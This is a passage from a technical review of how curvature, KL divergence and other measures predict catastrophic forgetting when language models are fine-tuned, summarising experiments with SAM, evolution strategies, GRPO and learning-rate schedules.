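times as large. With α = 1,000, that is about 250,000 times the damage of an ordinary gradient step. Splitting the training into many small steps reduces this disadvantage, because progress adds up while random movements partly cancel.

Shu and colleagues confirmed their formula in a simulation with a known Hessian, including cases where randomness made forgetting worse. They also trained T5 text models on sequences of classification tasks. In one sequence of four tasks, the zeroth-order method cut the forgetting score from 37.0 to 7.4, but their score for new learning fell from 73.2 to 57.5. When they applied the same kind of randomisation to exact gradients, separately within blocks of weights, the forgetting score was 6.6, with almost no loss of new learning.

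These results don't establish that lower curvature along the update was the reason. Two controls would help: gradient steps shrunk by the same factor, and gradient steps with ordinary noise added. Shu and colleagues name both but report no results for either. The T5 runs also used AdamW, a version of Adam that rescales the steps, so the updates may not have had the equal lengths the theory assumes.

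Evolution strategies also build updates from random perturbations, so they provide a test on larger language models. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in sequence, using either evolution strategies or GRPO, which follows gradients. The two methods reached similar accuracy, but evolution strategies moved the weights by 173 in total and GRPO by 1.84.

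Nearly all of the longer movement was a random walk. In a model with n weights, a walk of T steps of size s, with N noisy copies per step, has an expected squared length of s²Tn/N. For the first task, with s = 0.00075, 100 steps, 30 copies and about four billion weights, this formula predicts a distance of 87. The measured distance was 87.3. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) similarly gives 15,000 units of irrelevant movement for every unit in the direction of improvement.

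Hoy and colleagues then moved the trained models' weights further along each method's update. Over the same distance, the GRPO direction lowered scores on general knowledge and instruction following more than the evolution-strategies direction or a random one did. This is direct evidence in a language model that a gradient-based update points in a more damaging direction than a random one, although it comes from benchmark scores rather than measured curvature.

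Over the whole of training, however, evolution strategies lost 3.7 percentage points on general knowledge, while GRPO gained 0.8. On instruction following, evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. The difference in distance can explain why a safer direction didn't always mean less forgetting. An update 94 times longer has about 8,800 times the squared length. Under the quadratic approximation, a random update of that length does less damage than the GRPO update only if GRPO's α is above 8,800.

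*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger difference in distance in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. In training on an arithmetic game, evolution strategies moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO did. With evolution strategies, progress on the game had almost stopped after 200 steps, but accuracy on a common-sense test kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, that accuracy stayed stable. The continued random movement damaged an old ability while hardly affecting the new task.

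## Does curvature along the update predict how much is forgotten?

After fine-tuning, researchers can check the forgetting formula by comparing ½ΔᵀHΔ with the actual rise in the old loss. Watts and colleagues did this for small language models that they had pretrained in ways meant to change the curvature. Models with lower curvature along the update kept more of their old abilities for the same amount of new learning. But the formula usually overestimated the rise in loss, and its error was largest with long pretraining and high fine-tuning learning rates.

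### Pretraining for a flatter loss

Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) instead lowers the highest loss within a small distance ρ of them. Finding that highest point exactly would take too long, so each SAM step approximates it:

1. Compute the gradient at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ along the gradient, which is uphill.
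3. Compute a second gradient there.
4. Return to the original weights and take the training step with the second gradient.

Within distance ρ of the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, the loss rises by at most ½λρ². Watts and colleagues used ρ = 0.05, which gives a maximum rise of 0.25 for curvature 200 and 0.0006 for curvature 0.5. SAM therefore favours the flatter of two equally deep valleys.

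The kind of curvature that SAM reduces depends on the batch size, the number of examples used to compute each gradient. According to earlier theory, SAM reduces the trace of the Hessian when each batch is a single example, and the Hessian's largest eigenvalue when each batch is the whole dataset. Watts and colleagues used small batches, so they expected the trace to fall. A lower trace doesn't guarantee lower curvature along a later fine-tuning update, so they measured that curvature separately.

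The second gradient roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this extra computation in *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* by reusing the previous step's gradient for the uphill move. Their method needs T + 1 gradient calculations for T steps, instead of 2T. They designed it for Muon, an optimizer that gives all directions of a weight matrix's update equal strength.

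The other two methods Watts and colleagues tested change only the learning rate. In some pretraining runs they raised the peak rate, because a higher rate keeps sharpness down at the edge of stability. In others they shortened annealing, the last part of pretraining, when the rate falls and sharpness can rise.

### Comparing models that have learned equally well

A model may forget little only because it has learned little. Watts and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each pretrained model many times, with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01. For each level of loss on the new task, they looked for the run that raised the pretraining loss least. Comparing these runs across models shows how much old ability each model must lose for the same amount of learning.

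The range of learning rates tested can change which fine-tuning method appears to forget less. LoRA has a reputation for causing less forgetting than full fine-tuning, and *Optimizer-Model Consistency* reproduced that result when each method used the learning rate best for the new task. When all the tested learning rates were compared, full fine-tuning of GPT-2 could match or beat every LoRA run on both learning and forgetting.

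Watts and colleagues carried out more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs. Their models had 20, 60 or 150 million weights and were pretrained on 4 to 192 billion tokens of web text. The five fine-tuning datasets covered code (StarCoder), mathematics (GSM8K and StackMathQA), instructions (Tülu-3) and music (MusicPile). Watts and colleagues trained the standard models with AdamW, tuned its learning rate, and reused that rate for SAM, which gave AdamW an advantage.

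SAM gave a better tradeoff at all three model sizes and on all five datasets. The largest reported gain was for models with 60 million weights trained on 192 billion tokens. At the same StarCoder loss, pretraining loss rose by about 0.5 in the AdamW model and 0.1 in the SAM model, which is 80% less forgetting. The gain was smallest on Tülu-3, perhaps because its text most resembles the pretraining data.

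The 80% figure comes from a model pretrained on 3,200 tokens per weight, compared with about 570 for OLMo-2 7B. The gap between SAM and AdamW was narrower after shorter pretraining, so the benefit for larger models may be smaller. However, at 800 tokens per weight, the gap was wider for models with 60 and 150 million weights than for those with 20 million.

SAM models still forgot less when Watts and colleagues compared checkpoints with equal pretraining loss. They made this comparison because SAM models often had a slightly higher pretraining loss, so SAM might have reduced forgetting only by slowing training, with the model stopping before it became fragile. On three of the datasets, further pretraining with AdamW eventually made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting web text, a pattern known as overtraining. This did not happen with SAM within the training lengths tested.

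Higher peak learning rates also improved the tradeoff. For 60-million-weight models, the tradeoff kept improving up to the highest rate tried, 0.003, although the best base model was trained at 0.0003. This result is harder to attribute to curvature alone, because a tenfold higher learning rate changes much else about what a model learns.

### Shortening or removing the decay

Rofin and colleagues found that forgetting jumped when a model's pretraining learning rate began to fall, but they could only compare checkpoints from existing runs. Watts and colleagues varied the length of this decay, again in models with 60 million weights. The base model had the lowest loss when the decay took up 20% of training, but the tradeoff on StarCoder was best at 5%, the shortest decay they tried.

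In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, either at a constant learning rate after warmup or with one of six decaying schedules. They then fine-tuned every model on instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each.

The constant-rate models had a higher pretraining loss than the best decayed models, by 0.071 at the smaller size and 0.127 at the larger. After fine-tuning, their average scores were 0.3 and 1.1 points higher, respectively. When pretraining covered 2 trillion tokens, the one-billion-weight model's advantage was 0.7 points. These averages combine instruction following, general knowledge and truthfulness, so the gains could come from better learning as well as from less forgetting.

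Yano and colleagues also estimated the trace of the Hessian for the one-billion-weight models and found it two to three times higher after decay, on both pretraining and fine-tuning data. Across the schedules, models with a higher trace tended to score lower after fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.709. With only seven models, a correlation at least this strong would appear about 7% of the time if there were no real relationship. This is modest evidence that average curvature predicts results across models, but the trace doesn't measure curvature along the update.

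### Results for a one-billion-weight model

Watts and colleagues also tested SAM on OLMo-2-1B, an open model already pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. Starting from that checkpoint, they ran 50 billion tokens of mid-training twice, once with AdamW and once with SAM. SAM doubles the compute needed for this stage, but the stage is so short that this adds little more than 1% to the total. In a smaller experiment on a 60-million-weight model, using SAM only for the last 10% of pretraining had kept much of its benefit, which suggested that a short stage would be enough.

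Before fine-tuning, the two versions scored almost the same on average across ten benchmarks, with 43.2 for AdamW and 42.9 for SAM. Watts and colleagues compared how far fine-tuning lowered those scores when both versions had a similar loss on the new task. The drop was smaller with SAM than with AdamW, by 31% after training on MetaMath, a mathematics dataset, by 22% after StackMathQA and by 35% after Tülu-3. In their conference slides, Watts and colleagues give the MetaMath figure as 35% instead of 31%.

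The paper is inconsistent about MusicPile. Its results section describes the SAM model as more robust on all four datasets, but its conclusion says that SAM did not reduce forgetting after training on MusicPile. In the small models, MusicPile was one of the datasets where SAM helped most. A benefit measured on one model therefore doesn't reliably carry over to another, even for the same new task.

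Each version of OLMo-2-1B also came from a single mid-training run, so we can't tell how much the 22% to 35% reductions would vary by chance. The researchers chose the fine-tuning loss for the comparison by hand.

Quantization provides a test without fine-tuning. It stores each weight in fewer bits, so the update Δ consists of rounding errors. Storing the weights in 4 bits lowered the SAM model's average score 40% less than the AdamW model's, with both drops measured from a score of 43.2. Most of the difference comes from one benchmark of math word problems, GSM8K.

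| Version of OLMo-2-1B | GSM8K | Average of the other nine | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 44.0 | 43.1 | 43.2 |
| SAM | 42.5 | 43.0 | 42.9 |
| AdamW, 4-bit | 21.6 | 40.8 | 38.9 |
| SAM, 4-bit | 35.2 | 41.2 | 40.6 |

Without GSM8K, the reduction would be about 17%. Rounding errors also don't follow the gradient of a new task, so their effect probably depends more on average curvature than on the sharp directions in which fine-tuning tends to move the weights. In the small models, SAM likewise reduced the damage from random noise added to the weights.

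### Testing the quadratic formula

To test whether lower curvature explains these gains, Watts and colleagues fine-tuned the 60-million-weight models on StarCoder. For each run, they computed ½ΔᵀHΔ, where Δ is the actual weight update and H is the Hessian of the pretraining loss at the starting weights. They added this to the starting loss and compared the total with the loss measured after fine-tuning.

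The prediction was usually too high. It was close for low fine-tuning learning rates and after short pretraining, but the gap grew with a higher learning rate or longer pretraining. It was more accurate for SAM models than for AdamW models, and most accurate for AdamW models pretrained at high peak learning rates. So the formula works best for the models and fine-tuning learning rates that lead to the least forgetting.

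They also measured the directional curvature κ(Δ) at a single fine-tuning learning rate, 0.0004. It increased with longer pretraining, but it was consistently lower in the SAM models and increased more slowly. Among AdamW models pretrained on 192 billion tokens, it fell with every increase in the peak pretraining learning rate. They don't report κ(Δ) for shorter annealing, so the evidence linking annealing to curvature along the update is less direct.

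Watts and colleagues conclude that SAM reduces forgetting by flattening the loss along the update, not by shortening it. Their curvature measurements support the claim about flattening, but ruling out an effect of shorter updates also requires the update lengths, which they don't report separately. In earlier experiments on small models, Springer and colleagues found that update length depended on the fine-tuning learning rate and not on the amount of pretraining, but they didn't compare SAM with AdamW.

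Watts and colleagues measured curvature at one fixed learning rate, but the 80% reduction in forgetting comes from comparing runs with equal fine-tuning loss, which may have used different learning rates. Calculating distance and curvature for the matched runs would show how much of the reduction each accounts for.

Within one sweep of fine-tuning learning rates, a higher rate moves the weights further, so distance alone could make the predicted and actual losses rise together. Comparing starting models at a fixed rate is more informative about curvature. Models with lower curvature along the update also had better tradeoffs, across two optimizers and a range of peak rates, but all of them had 60 million weights and learned the same new task.

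### What an overestimate can forecast

If the old loss has no slope at the starting weights, its exact rise is half the squared distance to the final weights times an average of the curvature along the straight line between them, with points near the start counting most. An overestimate then means that the curvature was lower further along the line. A leftover downhill slope at the start could also cause an overestimate, since the formula leaves it out.

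The error can also go the other way. In the earlier example of a model whose only weight is its log-odds of refusing, the curvature is 0.09 at a refusal probability of 0.9. For a move of 3 in either direction, the formula gives a KL divergence of 0.405. The exact value is 0.200 if the model becomes more likely to refuse, because the curvature falls along the way. It is 0.768 if the model becomes more likely to comply, because the curvature first rises to 0.25.

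In language models, the quadratic formula has predicted both too little loss and too much. In their study of overtraining, Springer and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised the loss of three small models well above the quadratic prediction. Watts and colleagues call the formula a rough upper bound, but it exceeded the actual loss only in most of their runs, not all.

Even a dependable upper bound could rule out serious forgetting only when the predicted rise in loss was small. A predicted rise of 0.02 would be small enough, but a predicted rise of 2 would be compatible with anything from no forgetting to a great deal. To rank runs, the formula would have to overestimate the rise by a similar factor in all of them, but in these experiments that factor varied with the fine-tuning learning rate, the length of pretraining and the optimizer.

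Su and Zhang produced a one-sided forecast that can be calculated before the fine-tuning run it covers. They first do a reference run and record how close each fact's margin comes to zero, the point at which the model gets the fact wrong. The margin's smallest distance from a boundary just above zero is a. They also nudge the weights at several points in the run and measure how much a nudge's effect on the margin changes over time. From this they calculate R, a limit on the error that such changes could cause. If R is smaller than a, they can use a probability bound to certify that the chance of forgetting the fact is below 5%.

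This bound held in all 112 conditions they tested in new runs, with models of up to 14 billion weights. A simpler version that ignored R failed in 14 conditions. Every failure involved facts for which R was at least as large as a, but most such facts survived fine-tuning. The full bound can therefore identify facts that are probably safe, but it can't predict which of the others the model will forget.

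Their results also suggest that local measurements are of limited use in ordinary fine-tuning. The runs used plain stochastic gradient descent for only 40 or 80 steps. With Adam, the effect of a nudge stopped being proportional to its size after about ten steps.

### The same starting model with different optimizers

A forecast based only on the starting model would also miss the effect of the fine-tuning optimizer. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* pretrained GPT-2 small with either AdamW or Muon, then fine-tuned each version with both. On mathematics, instructions and code, the best tradeoff between learning and forgetting always came from using the same optimizer in both stages. Plain stochastic gradient descent could learn the new tasks reasonably well but caused much more forgetting for the same amount of learning.

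The proposed explanation is that each optimizer leaves a particular pattern in the signals passing between layers. These signals help determine which directions are sharp, and updates from the same optimizer fit that pattern better. In AdamW models, for example, the inputs to each layer were sparser, with a few large values dominating. This explanation relies on a simplified theory that treats layers separately, but the experiments show that one checkpoint can forget different amounts even at the same new-task loss. Watts and colleagues used AdamW for all their fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether SAM models would keep their advantage under another optimizer.

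### Relative critical sharpness

Relative critical sharpness can be measured before fine-tuning begins. Kalra and colleagues compute an update for the new task, then test how far the weights can move along it before the old loss rises. They search for that point and convert the learning rate to sharpness in the same way as for ordinary critical sharpness.

Let d be the direction of the new task's step, and let g₁ and H₁ be the gradient and Hessian of the old loss. If the step at first lowers the old loss, and the curvature along it is positive, the quadratic approximation gives a relative critical sharpness of about

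dᵀH₁d / dᵀg₁

The numerator of relative critical sharpness is the curvature along the update, as in the forgetting formula. The denominator is the old loss's slope along the same update, which the forgetting formula leaves out. If dᵀH₁d is 20, relative critical sharpness is 20 when dᵀg₁ is 1 and 200 when dᵀg₁ is 0.1, so the second update looks ten times sharper even though the curvature is the same. If the slope is uphill, even the smallest step raises the old loss and the measure becomes infinite.

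A high value can therefore mean that the old loss curves strongly along the update, or that the new task's update does little to reduce the old loss. Both suggest that the model may forget, but only the first involves curvature.

### Choosing a data mixture for OLMo-2 7B

Mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning data is a common way to limit forgetting. Kalra and colleagues used relative critical sharpness to estimate how much to include when training OLMo-2 7B on mathematics. They varied the share of ordinary web text, computed an update for each mixture, and measured how large a step along that update could be before each of several losses would increase. They kept the model's weights fixed during these measurements.

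When the mixture was mostly mathematics, relative critical sharpness was about ten times higher for the web-text loss than for the other losses. Adding web text lowered the sharpness for the web-text loss. One would expect this drop even if the loss's curvature stayed the same, provided the added text made the update reduce that loss. When the mixture was almost all web text, the losses on mathematics and general-knowledge questions limited the step size most. The sharpness curves crossed at a web-text share of about 0.7, where the model could take the largest step without raising any of the losses.

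Kalra and colleagues then trained the model on different mixtures and at different learning rates for 16,000 steps (about a billion tokens). They tested it on GSM8K and on MMLU, a broad set of knowledge and reasoning questions. GSM8K scores were generally highest with little web text and a learning rate high enough that the first step would raise the pretraining loss. But the model kept its MMLU score best with more web text and a lower learning rate. The best compromise they found was about 60% web text with a learning rate of 0.00003.

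The predicted best mixture, 0.7, was close to the observed 0.6, and the prediction used only measurements from the starting model. That makes it more of a forecast than the test by Watts and colleagues, which needed the finished update. But it didn't predict how much any run would forget. The observed value also depends on how one weighs GSM8K against MMLU, since someone who cared only about mathematics would have chosen much less web text.

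All the evidence comes from one sweep over mixtures and learning rates, starting from one model. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) warns that the best data ratio can change with model size, the amount of training and how often the data repeats. A critical learning rate for the first step also can't account for how the loss landscape changes over the next 16,000 steps.

Kalra and colleagues made a second prediction, for the full mixture that the developers of OLMo-2 used in mid-training. The curves again crossed at a web-text share of about 0.6, compared with the 0.47 the developers chose. Kalra and colleagues left testing this prediction with training runs to future work.

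## Does curvature predict forgetting better than simpler measures do?

Measuring curvature along an update takes old data, extra gradient computations and a finished fine-tuning run. Comparing two models' outputs or measuring the distance between their weights takes much less. In the broadest comparison of such measures, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models predicted forgetting far better than a curvature-weighted distance did. But they ranked the measures on a small image classifier, and later studies of language models found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting.

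### The comparison in *RL's Razor*

Ranking many predictors takes hundreds of runs, which would require too much compute with language models, so Shenfeld and colleagues used a three-layer network with about half a million weights. They pretrained it on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how far its accuracy on clothing fell. The digit task only required the network to tell odd from even, so any even label was correct for a 4. Two networks could therefore both solve the task perfectly with very different output probabilities.

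They fine-tuned with reinforcement learning and with several sets of fixed labels, at 15 learning rates, which gave about 500 checkpoints per method. They then fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting from each measure and calculated R², the share of the variance in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | Inputs it uses | R² |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, averaged over the original network's outputs | New task | 0.96 |
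| KL divergence, averaged over the fine-tuned network's outputs | New task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute change in probabilities) | New task | 0.80 |
| Fisher-weighted size of the weight change | Old task | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | None | 0.58 |
| Euclidean distance between output probabilities | New task | 0.56 |
| L1 size of the weight change (sum of absolute changes) | None | 0.34 |

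Only the Fisher-weighted measure uses curvature. It predicted forgetting better than the L1 size did, but no better than the spectral norm. The spectral norm is the most that the change in a weight matrix can stretch any input, and computing it requires no data. The list doesn't include the plain Euclidean distance between the weights, so we can't tell how much the Fisher weighting itself added.

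Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the effect of KL by changing the training labels. For each digit image, they calculated which distribution over correct labels was closest in KL to the original network's predictions. For an image of a 4, any even label was correct. If the network gave probabilities of 0.5 to 4, 0.3 to 8 and 0.2 to odd labels, the closest correct distribution would give 0.625 to 4 and 0.375 to 8. Training on these distributions caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, whereas training on arbitrary correct labels caused more. This is better evidence than a correlation, but changing the labels also changes the length and direction of the update, so KL may not be the cause of the difference in forgetting.

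For language models, the paper reports a fit only for KL, with an R² of 0.71 for Qwen2.5-3B fine-tuned on mathematics, science questions and tool use. It attributes the lower value to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy.

### Why Fisher-weighted distance did worse

For a small enough update, ½ΔᵀFΔ is approximately the KL divergence on the inputs used to compute F, so one might expect the two measures to predict forgetting about equally well. The gap in their accuracy could come from the choice of inputs, the size of the updates or the quality of the Fisher estimate.

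The choice of inputs should have favoured the Fisher measure, because Shenfeld and colleagues computed F on the old task, where the forgetting happens. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a guarantee for KL on old-task inputs:

change in expected old-task reward ≤ B√(H · KL / 2)

Here B is the range of the reward, H is the answer length in tokens, and KL is the average per token. With rewards between 0 and 1 and 100-token answers, an average KL of 0.0002 limits the change in reward to 0.1. An average of 0.02 gives a limit of 1, which is already the largest possible change. The paper points out that limiting KL on the new task can prevent forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old. In the small network, both tasks used the same kind of small image and the same ten outputs, which may have kept drift on one task closely linked to drift on the other.

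Large updates are a more plausible cause, but only if they affect some runs more than others. The fitted curve could correct for much of the quadratic approximation's error if that error depended only on the Fisher-weighted distance, but it can't correct for errors that depend on direction. In the earlier example of a model whose single weight is its log-odds of refusing, the quadratic estimate was the same in both directions, but the true KL was nearly four times as high in one as in the other.

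Local predictions can fail badly in language models too. For the facts where Su and Zhang's simplified forgetting bound failed, margins varied across repeated runs by a median of 14.6 times as much as their local model predicted. That local model used slopes rather than curvature, and these facts were its worst cases.

The Fisher estimate may also have been crude. Shenfeld and colleagues don't specify whether they used the whole matrix or only its diagonal, which is the usual shortcut. Suppose two weights each have a diagonal entry of 1, and the entry linking them is 0.99. Raising both weights by 0.1 gives a KL of about 0.0199, while raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 gives about 0.0001, because their effects almost cancel. The diagonal alone gives 0.01 in both cases.

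Shenfeld and colleagues measured changes in output probabilities only on the new task, so their results don't separate these explanations. Measuring KL on the clothing images in the same runs would help. If it predicted forgetting as well as new-task KL did, the problem would lie in the quadratic approximation or the Fisher estimate. Comparing only very small updates, where the approximation is accurate, could then show which.

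### Weighted and plain distance in language models

Fisher-weighted squared distance tracked forgetting more closely than plain squared distance in a comparison using Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. *MixSD* (2026), a paper on teaching models new facts, made the comparison to test whether forgetting depends more on the size of an update or on its direction. With about 40 checkpoints at each of three model sizes, the weighted measure correlated with forgetting at 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57, and the plain one at 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10. Squared, these correlations mean that the weighted measure accounted for 31% to 67% of the variance in forgetting in a straight-line fit, and the plain one for at most 12%.

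These correlations used only the diagonal of the empirical Fisher, a rough estimate of curvature, but it was still much more informative than distance alone. Checkpoints from the same run resemble one another, though, so 40 checkpoints provide less evidence than 40 separate runs. The comparison also doesn't show whether the Fisher measure would predict forgetting better than KL in a language model.

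The paper's explanation for harmful directions suggests that the original model's loss on the new training answers, which can be measured before fine-tuning, may also predict forgetting. Training on answers to which the model assigns low probability should push its weights into sensitive directions. In one test, Qwen3-4B learned invented facts almost perfectly from standard answers, but its average score on five general benchmarks fell from 82.6 to 43.2. When it instead learned from answers it had written itself while shown the fact, the average fell only to 76.4. Self-written answers didn't help Qwen3-1.7B, whose average fell from 56.5 to 14.3 with standard answers and to 8.6 with its own.

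### Attempts to replicate the KL result

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL on the new task and forgetting, across models, training methods and tasks. A linear fit would therefore account for 27% of the variance in forgetting, compared with the 71% that Shenfeld and colleagues obtained with a quadratic fit.

Much of that relationship seems to come from the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues give separate results for two small models on three tasks, and in all six cases reinforcement learning had both the lowest KL and the least forgetting. KL was poor at ranking the two more similar methods they compared, supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers and supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. The version with the higher KL forgot more in only two of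 the six cases.

KL values are also hard to compare across tasks. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on its own answers to general-knowledge questions, its KL was 3.0 and its scores on other tasks fell by 14.0 points. When it was trained on its own answers to instruction-following prompts, its KL was 25.0 but its scores fell by only 3.0 points. On an arithmetic game, KL reached 896. Values that high suggest the researchers summed KL over whole answers, which makes it grow with answer length.

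In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) found that the direction of the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting depended on the training data. They fine-tuned chat models on either biomedical documents or synthetic news articles that contradicted what the models knew, and correlated KL divergence on the training data with the fall in two abilities. A positive correlation means more KL divergence went with more forgetting.

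| Model | Training data | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedicine | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Biomedicine | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation is based on only six runs, a small sample that Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge. With six runs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in size to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and none of these does. The results don't confirm the KL relationship, but they are too noisy to refute it. Forgetting was also generally milder after training on biomedicine, so there was less for any measure to predict.

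Abdi and colleagues measured KL on both the new task and earlier tasks. When they trained with evolution strategies, accuracy on an earlier task clearly fell as KL rose. They found no such association with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, but their version penalised KL during training and accuracy on the earlier task stayed stable, so there was again little forgetting to predict. Still, only the model trained with GRPO could drift considerably without forgetting, so a single KL threshold wouldn't work for both methods.

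*Denser ≠ Better* (2026), which studies models that learn from their own outputs, assumes a law relating KL divergence to forgetting for models with equal success on the new task. It then derives from this law that a poorly matched teacher causes extra forgetting, so that conclusion is only as reliable as the law.

### Penalising KL on new or old data

Padmanabhan and colleagues added a KL penalty on drift while training on their new documents. The penalty should reduce forgetting if drift on the new task causes it, but the benefit was inconsistent. After Qwen2.5-7B trained on the news articles, its mathematics score fell from 49.9 to 24.5 without the penalty and to 27.6 with it.

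A penalty on old data worked much better in Marek, Cho and colleagues' *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026). They fine-tuned a small language model on mathematical text and Llama-3.2-1B on a hardware description language. Penalising KL divergence on pretraining-like text almost eliminated forgetting, whether the text came from a dataset or from the model itself. This fits the theory that drift on old inputs is what matters. But the penalty on the small model was 100 times as strong as the one Padmanabhan and colleagues used, so the choice of data may not explain all of the difference.

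KL divergence on old data is closer to a measurement of forgetting than a prediction of it. On text sampled from the original model, it equals the average rise in loss, which is one kind of forgetting. It is useful for monitoring or limiting damage during training, but it can't be used to forecast that damage before training starts.

### Learning rate and current loss

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, propose a predictor that needs only the learning rate η and the current training loss L. In plain gradient descent, a step moves the weights by η times the length of the gradient. They prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, the gradient is no longer than a constant times √L. The rise in the old loss during one step is therefore at most

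C₁η√L + C₂η²L

C₁ and C₂ are worst-case bounds, across all directions, on the slope and curvature of the log-probabilities on old data. The slope term dominates for small steps, but the usual forgetting formula drops it and keeps the curvature term. η√L is therefore a proxy for the length of a step and contains no information about its direction.

At a constant learning rate, a batch with a loss of 4 has a bound about four times as high as one with a loss of 0.25. Prashant and colleagues keep η√L roughly constant by lowering the rate when the loss is high and raising it as the loss falls. They tested this schedule on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B, which learned facts about fictional authors, chemistry or the Galician language. Summed over the six combinations of model and subject, average benchmark scores fell by 61.9 points with standard fine-tuning and by 3.9 with the new schedule, a reduction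 of 93%. Scores improved in two cases under the new schedule, and counting only the declines gives 5.7 points, a reduction of 91%.

Simpler ways of restraining training did less well than the adaptive schedule. When Qwen3-4B learned the author facts, using a lower learning rate with a standard schedule reduced the average drop in benchmark scores from 9.6 points to 1.5, but it also lowered accuracy on the new facts from 83.5% to 65.8%. The adaptive schedule reached 83.3% accuracy with no average drop in benchmark scores. Clipping the gradients to a tenth of their usual maximum length hardly helped, as expected, because AdamW's rescaling of each step largely cancels any uniform shrinking.

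A penalty on the distance from the original weights also had little effect. Across the six combinations, the benchmark loss with this penalty was 59.4 points, 4% less than without it. The penalty may have been too weak, since Prashant and colleagues used a single strength and don't report how far the weights moved.

The schedule's success doesn't establish that η√L predicts forgetting. Prashant and colleagues don't measure how the two correlate across runs, and they say they did not design the analysis to show that the bound is tight. In addition, the proof is for plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW.

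The learning rate alone predicts forgetting only within a certain range. Marek and colleagues pretrained models with six million weights on English and fine-tuned them on Spanish until they reached the same loss. Lowering the fine-tuning rate reduced forgetting, but by less and less. Once the rate was low enough, halving it doubled the number of steps and left forgetting unchanged. The sum of η√L over the run would also stay about the same in that case, so it may predict total forgetting better than the learning rate does.

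### Predicting which abilities will suffer

A single number such as KL doesn't show which abilities a model will lose. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that a simple indicator is how much each ability had improved between the base model and the chat model. Instruction following, mathematics and coding had improved most, and usually fell most after fine-tuning. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later fall was 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.94 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.83 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.56 for Qwen3-8B.

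These correlations may be somewhat inflated, because the chat model's score is used to calculate both the earlier gain and the later fall. If that score is too high by chance, both look larger. But several of the changes are far too large for this to be the main reason. Llama's instruction-following score, for example, rose from 15.6 to 85.3 in its original post-training and fell to 68.1 after fine-tuning on the news articles. Unlike KL or the curvature along an update, the earlier gain can be calculated before fine-tuning starts, although this requires scores for the base model.

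### The predictors side by side

The table gives the best and worst results for each predictor of forgetting, where r is a correlation. The studies used different models and measured forgetting differently, so the figures don't form a strict ranking.

| Predictor | What it needs | When it is available | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL on the new task | New-task inputs and both models' probabilities | During or after fine-tuning | R² of 0.96 in a small network and 0.71 in language models (Shenfeld and colleagues) | r of −0.55 over six runs (Padmanabhan and colleagues) |
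| KL on old data | Old or self-generated text and both models' probabilities | During or after fine-tuning | Penalising it nearly eliminated forgetting (Marek and colleagues) | No association under GRPO (Abdi and colleagues) |
| Fisher-weighted distance | Old data, gradients and the update | During or after fine-tuning | r of 0.82 (*MixSD*) | r of 0.56 (*MixSD*) |
| Quadratic formula, ½ΔᵀHΔ | Old data, a Hessian-vector product and the update | During or after fine-tuning | Close to the true loss at low fine-tuning rates (Watts and colleagues) | Far below the true loss in three small models (Springer and colleagues) |
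| Sharpness of the starting model | Old data and many Hessian-vector products | Before fine-tuning | R² of 0.85 over six tasks (Ung and colleagues) | The same starting model lost 4 or 38 points, depending on the new task (Ung and colleagues) |
| Relative critical sharpness | Old data, a trial update and a few forward passes | Before fine-tuning | Predicted a best web-text share of 0.7, against 0.6 observed (Kalra and colleagues) | No test of how much a run forgets |
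| Unweighted size of the weight change | Both sets of weights | During or after fine-tuning | R² of 0.58 for the spectral norm (Shenfeld and colleagues) | r of 0.02 for squared distance (*MixSD*) |
| Learning rate × √loss | The training loss | At each training step | Keeping it steady cut forgetting by 93% (Prashant and colleagues) | No reported correlation with forgetting |
| Earlier gain from post-training | Benchmark scores of the base and chat models | Before fine-tuning | r of 0.98 across abilities (Padmanabhan and colleagues) | r of 0.56 across abilities (Padmanabhan and colleagues) |

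## Which abilities do sharp directions carry, and does protecting them prevent forgetting?

A strong correlation between curvature and forgetting does not show that curvature causes forgetting. Experiments that intervene on a model give stricter tests. Some delete parts of the weights according to their curvature and record which abilities the model loses. Others prevent fine-tuning from moving the weights along sharp directions and check whether the model keeps its earlier abilities.

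### Deleting the flat components

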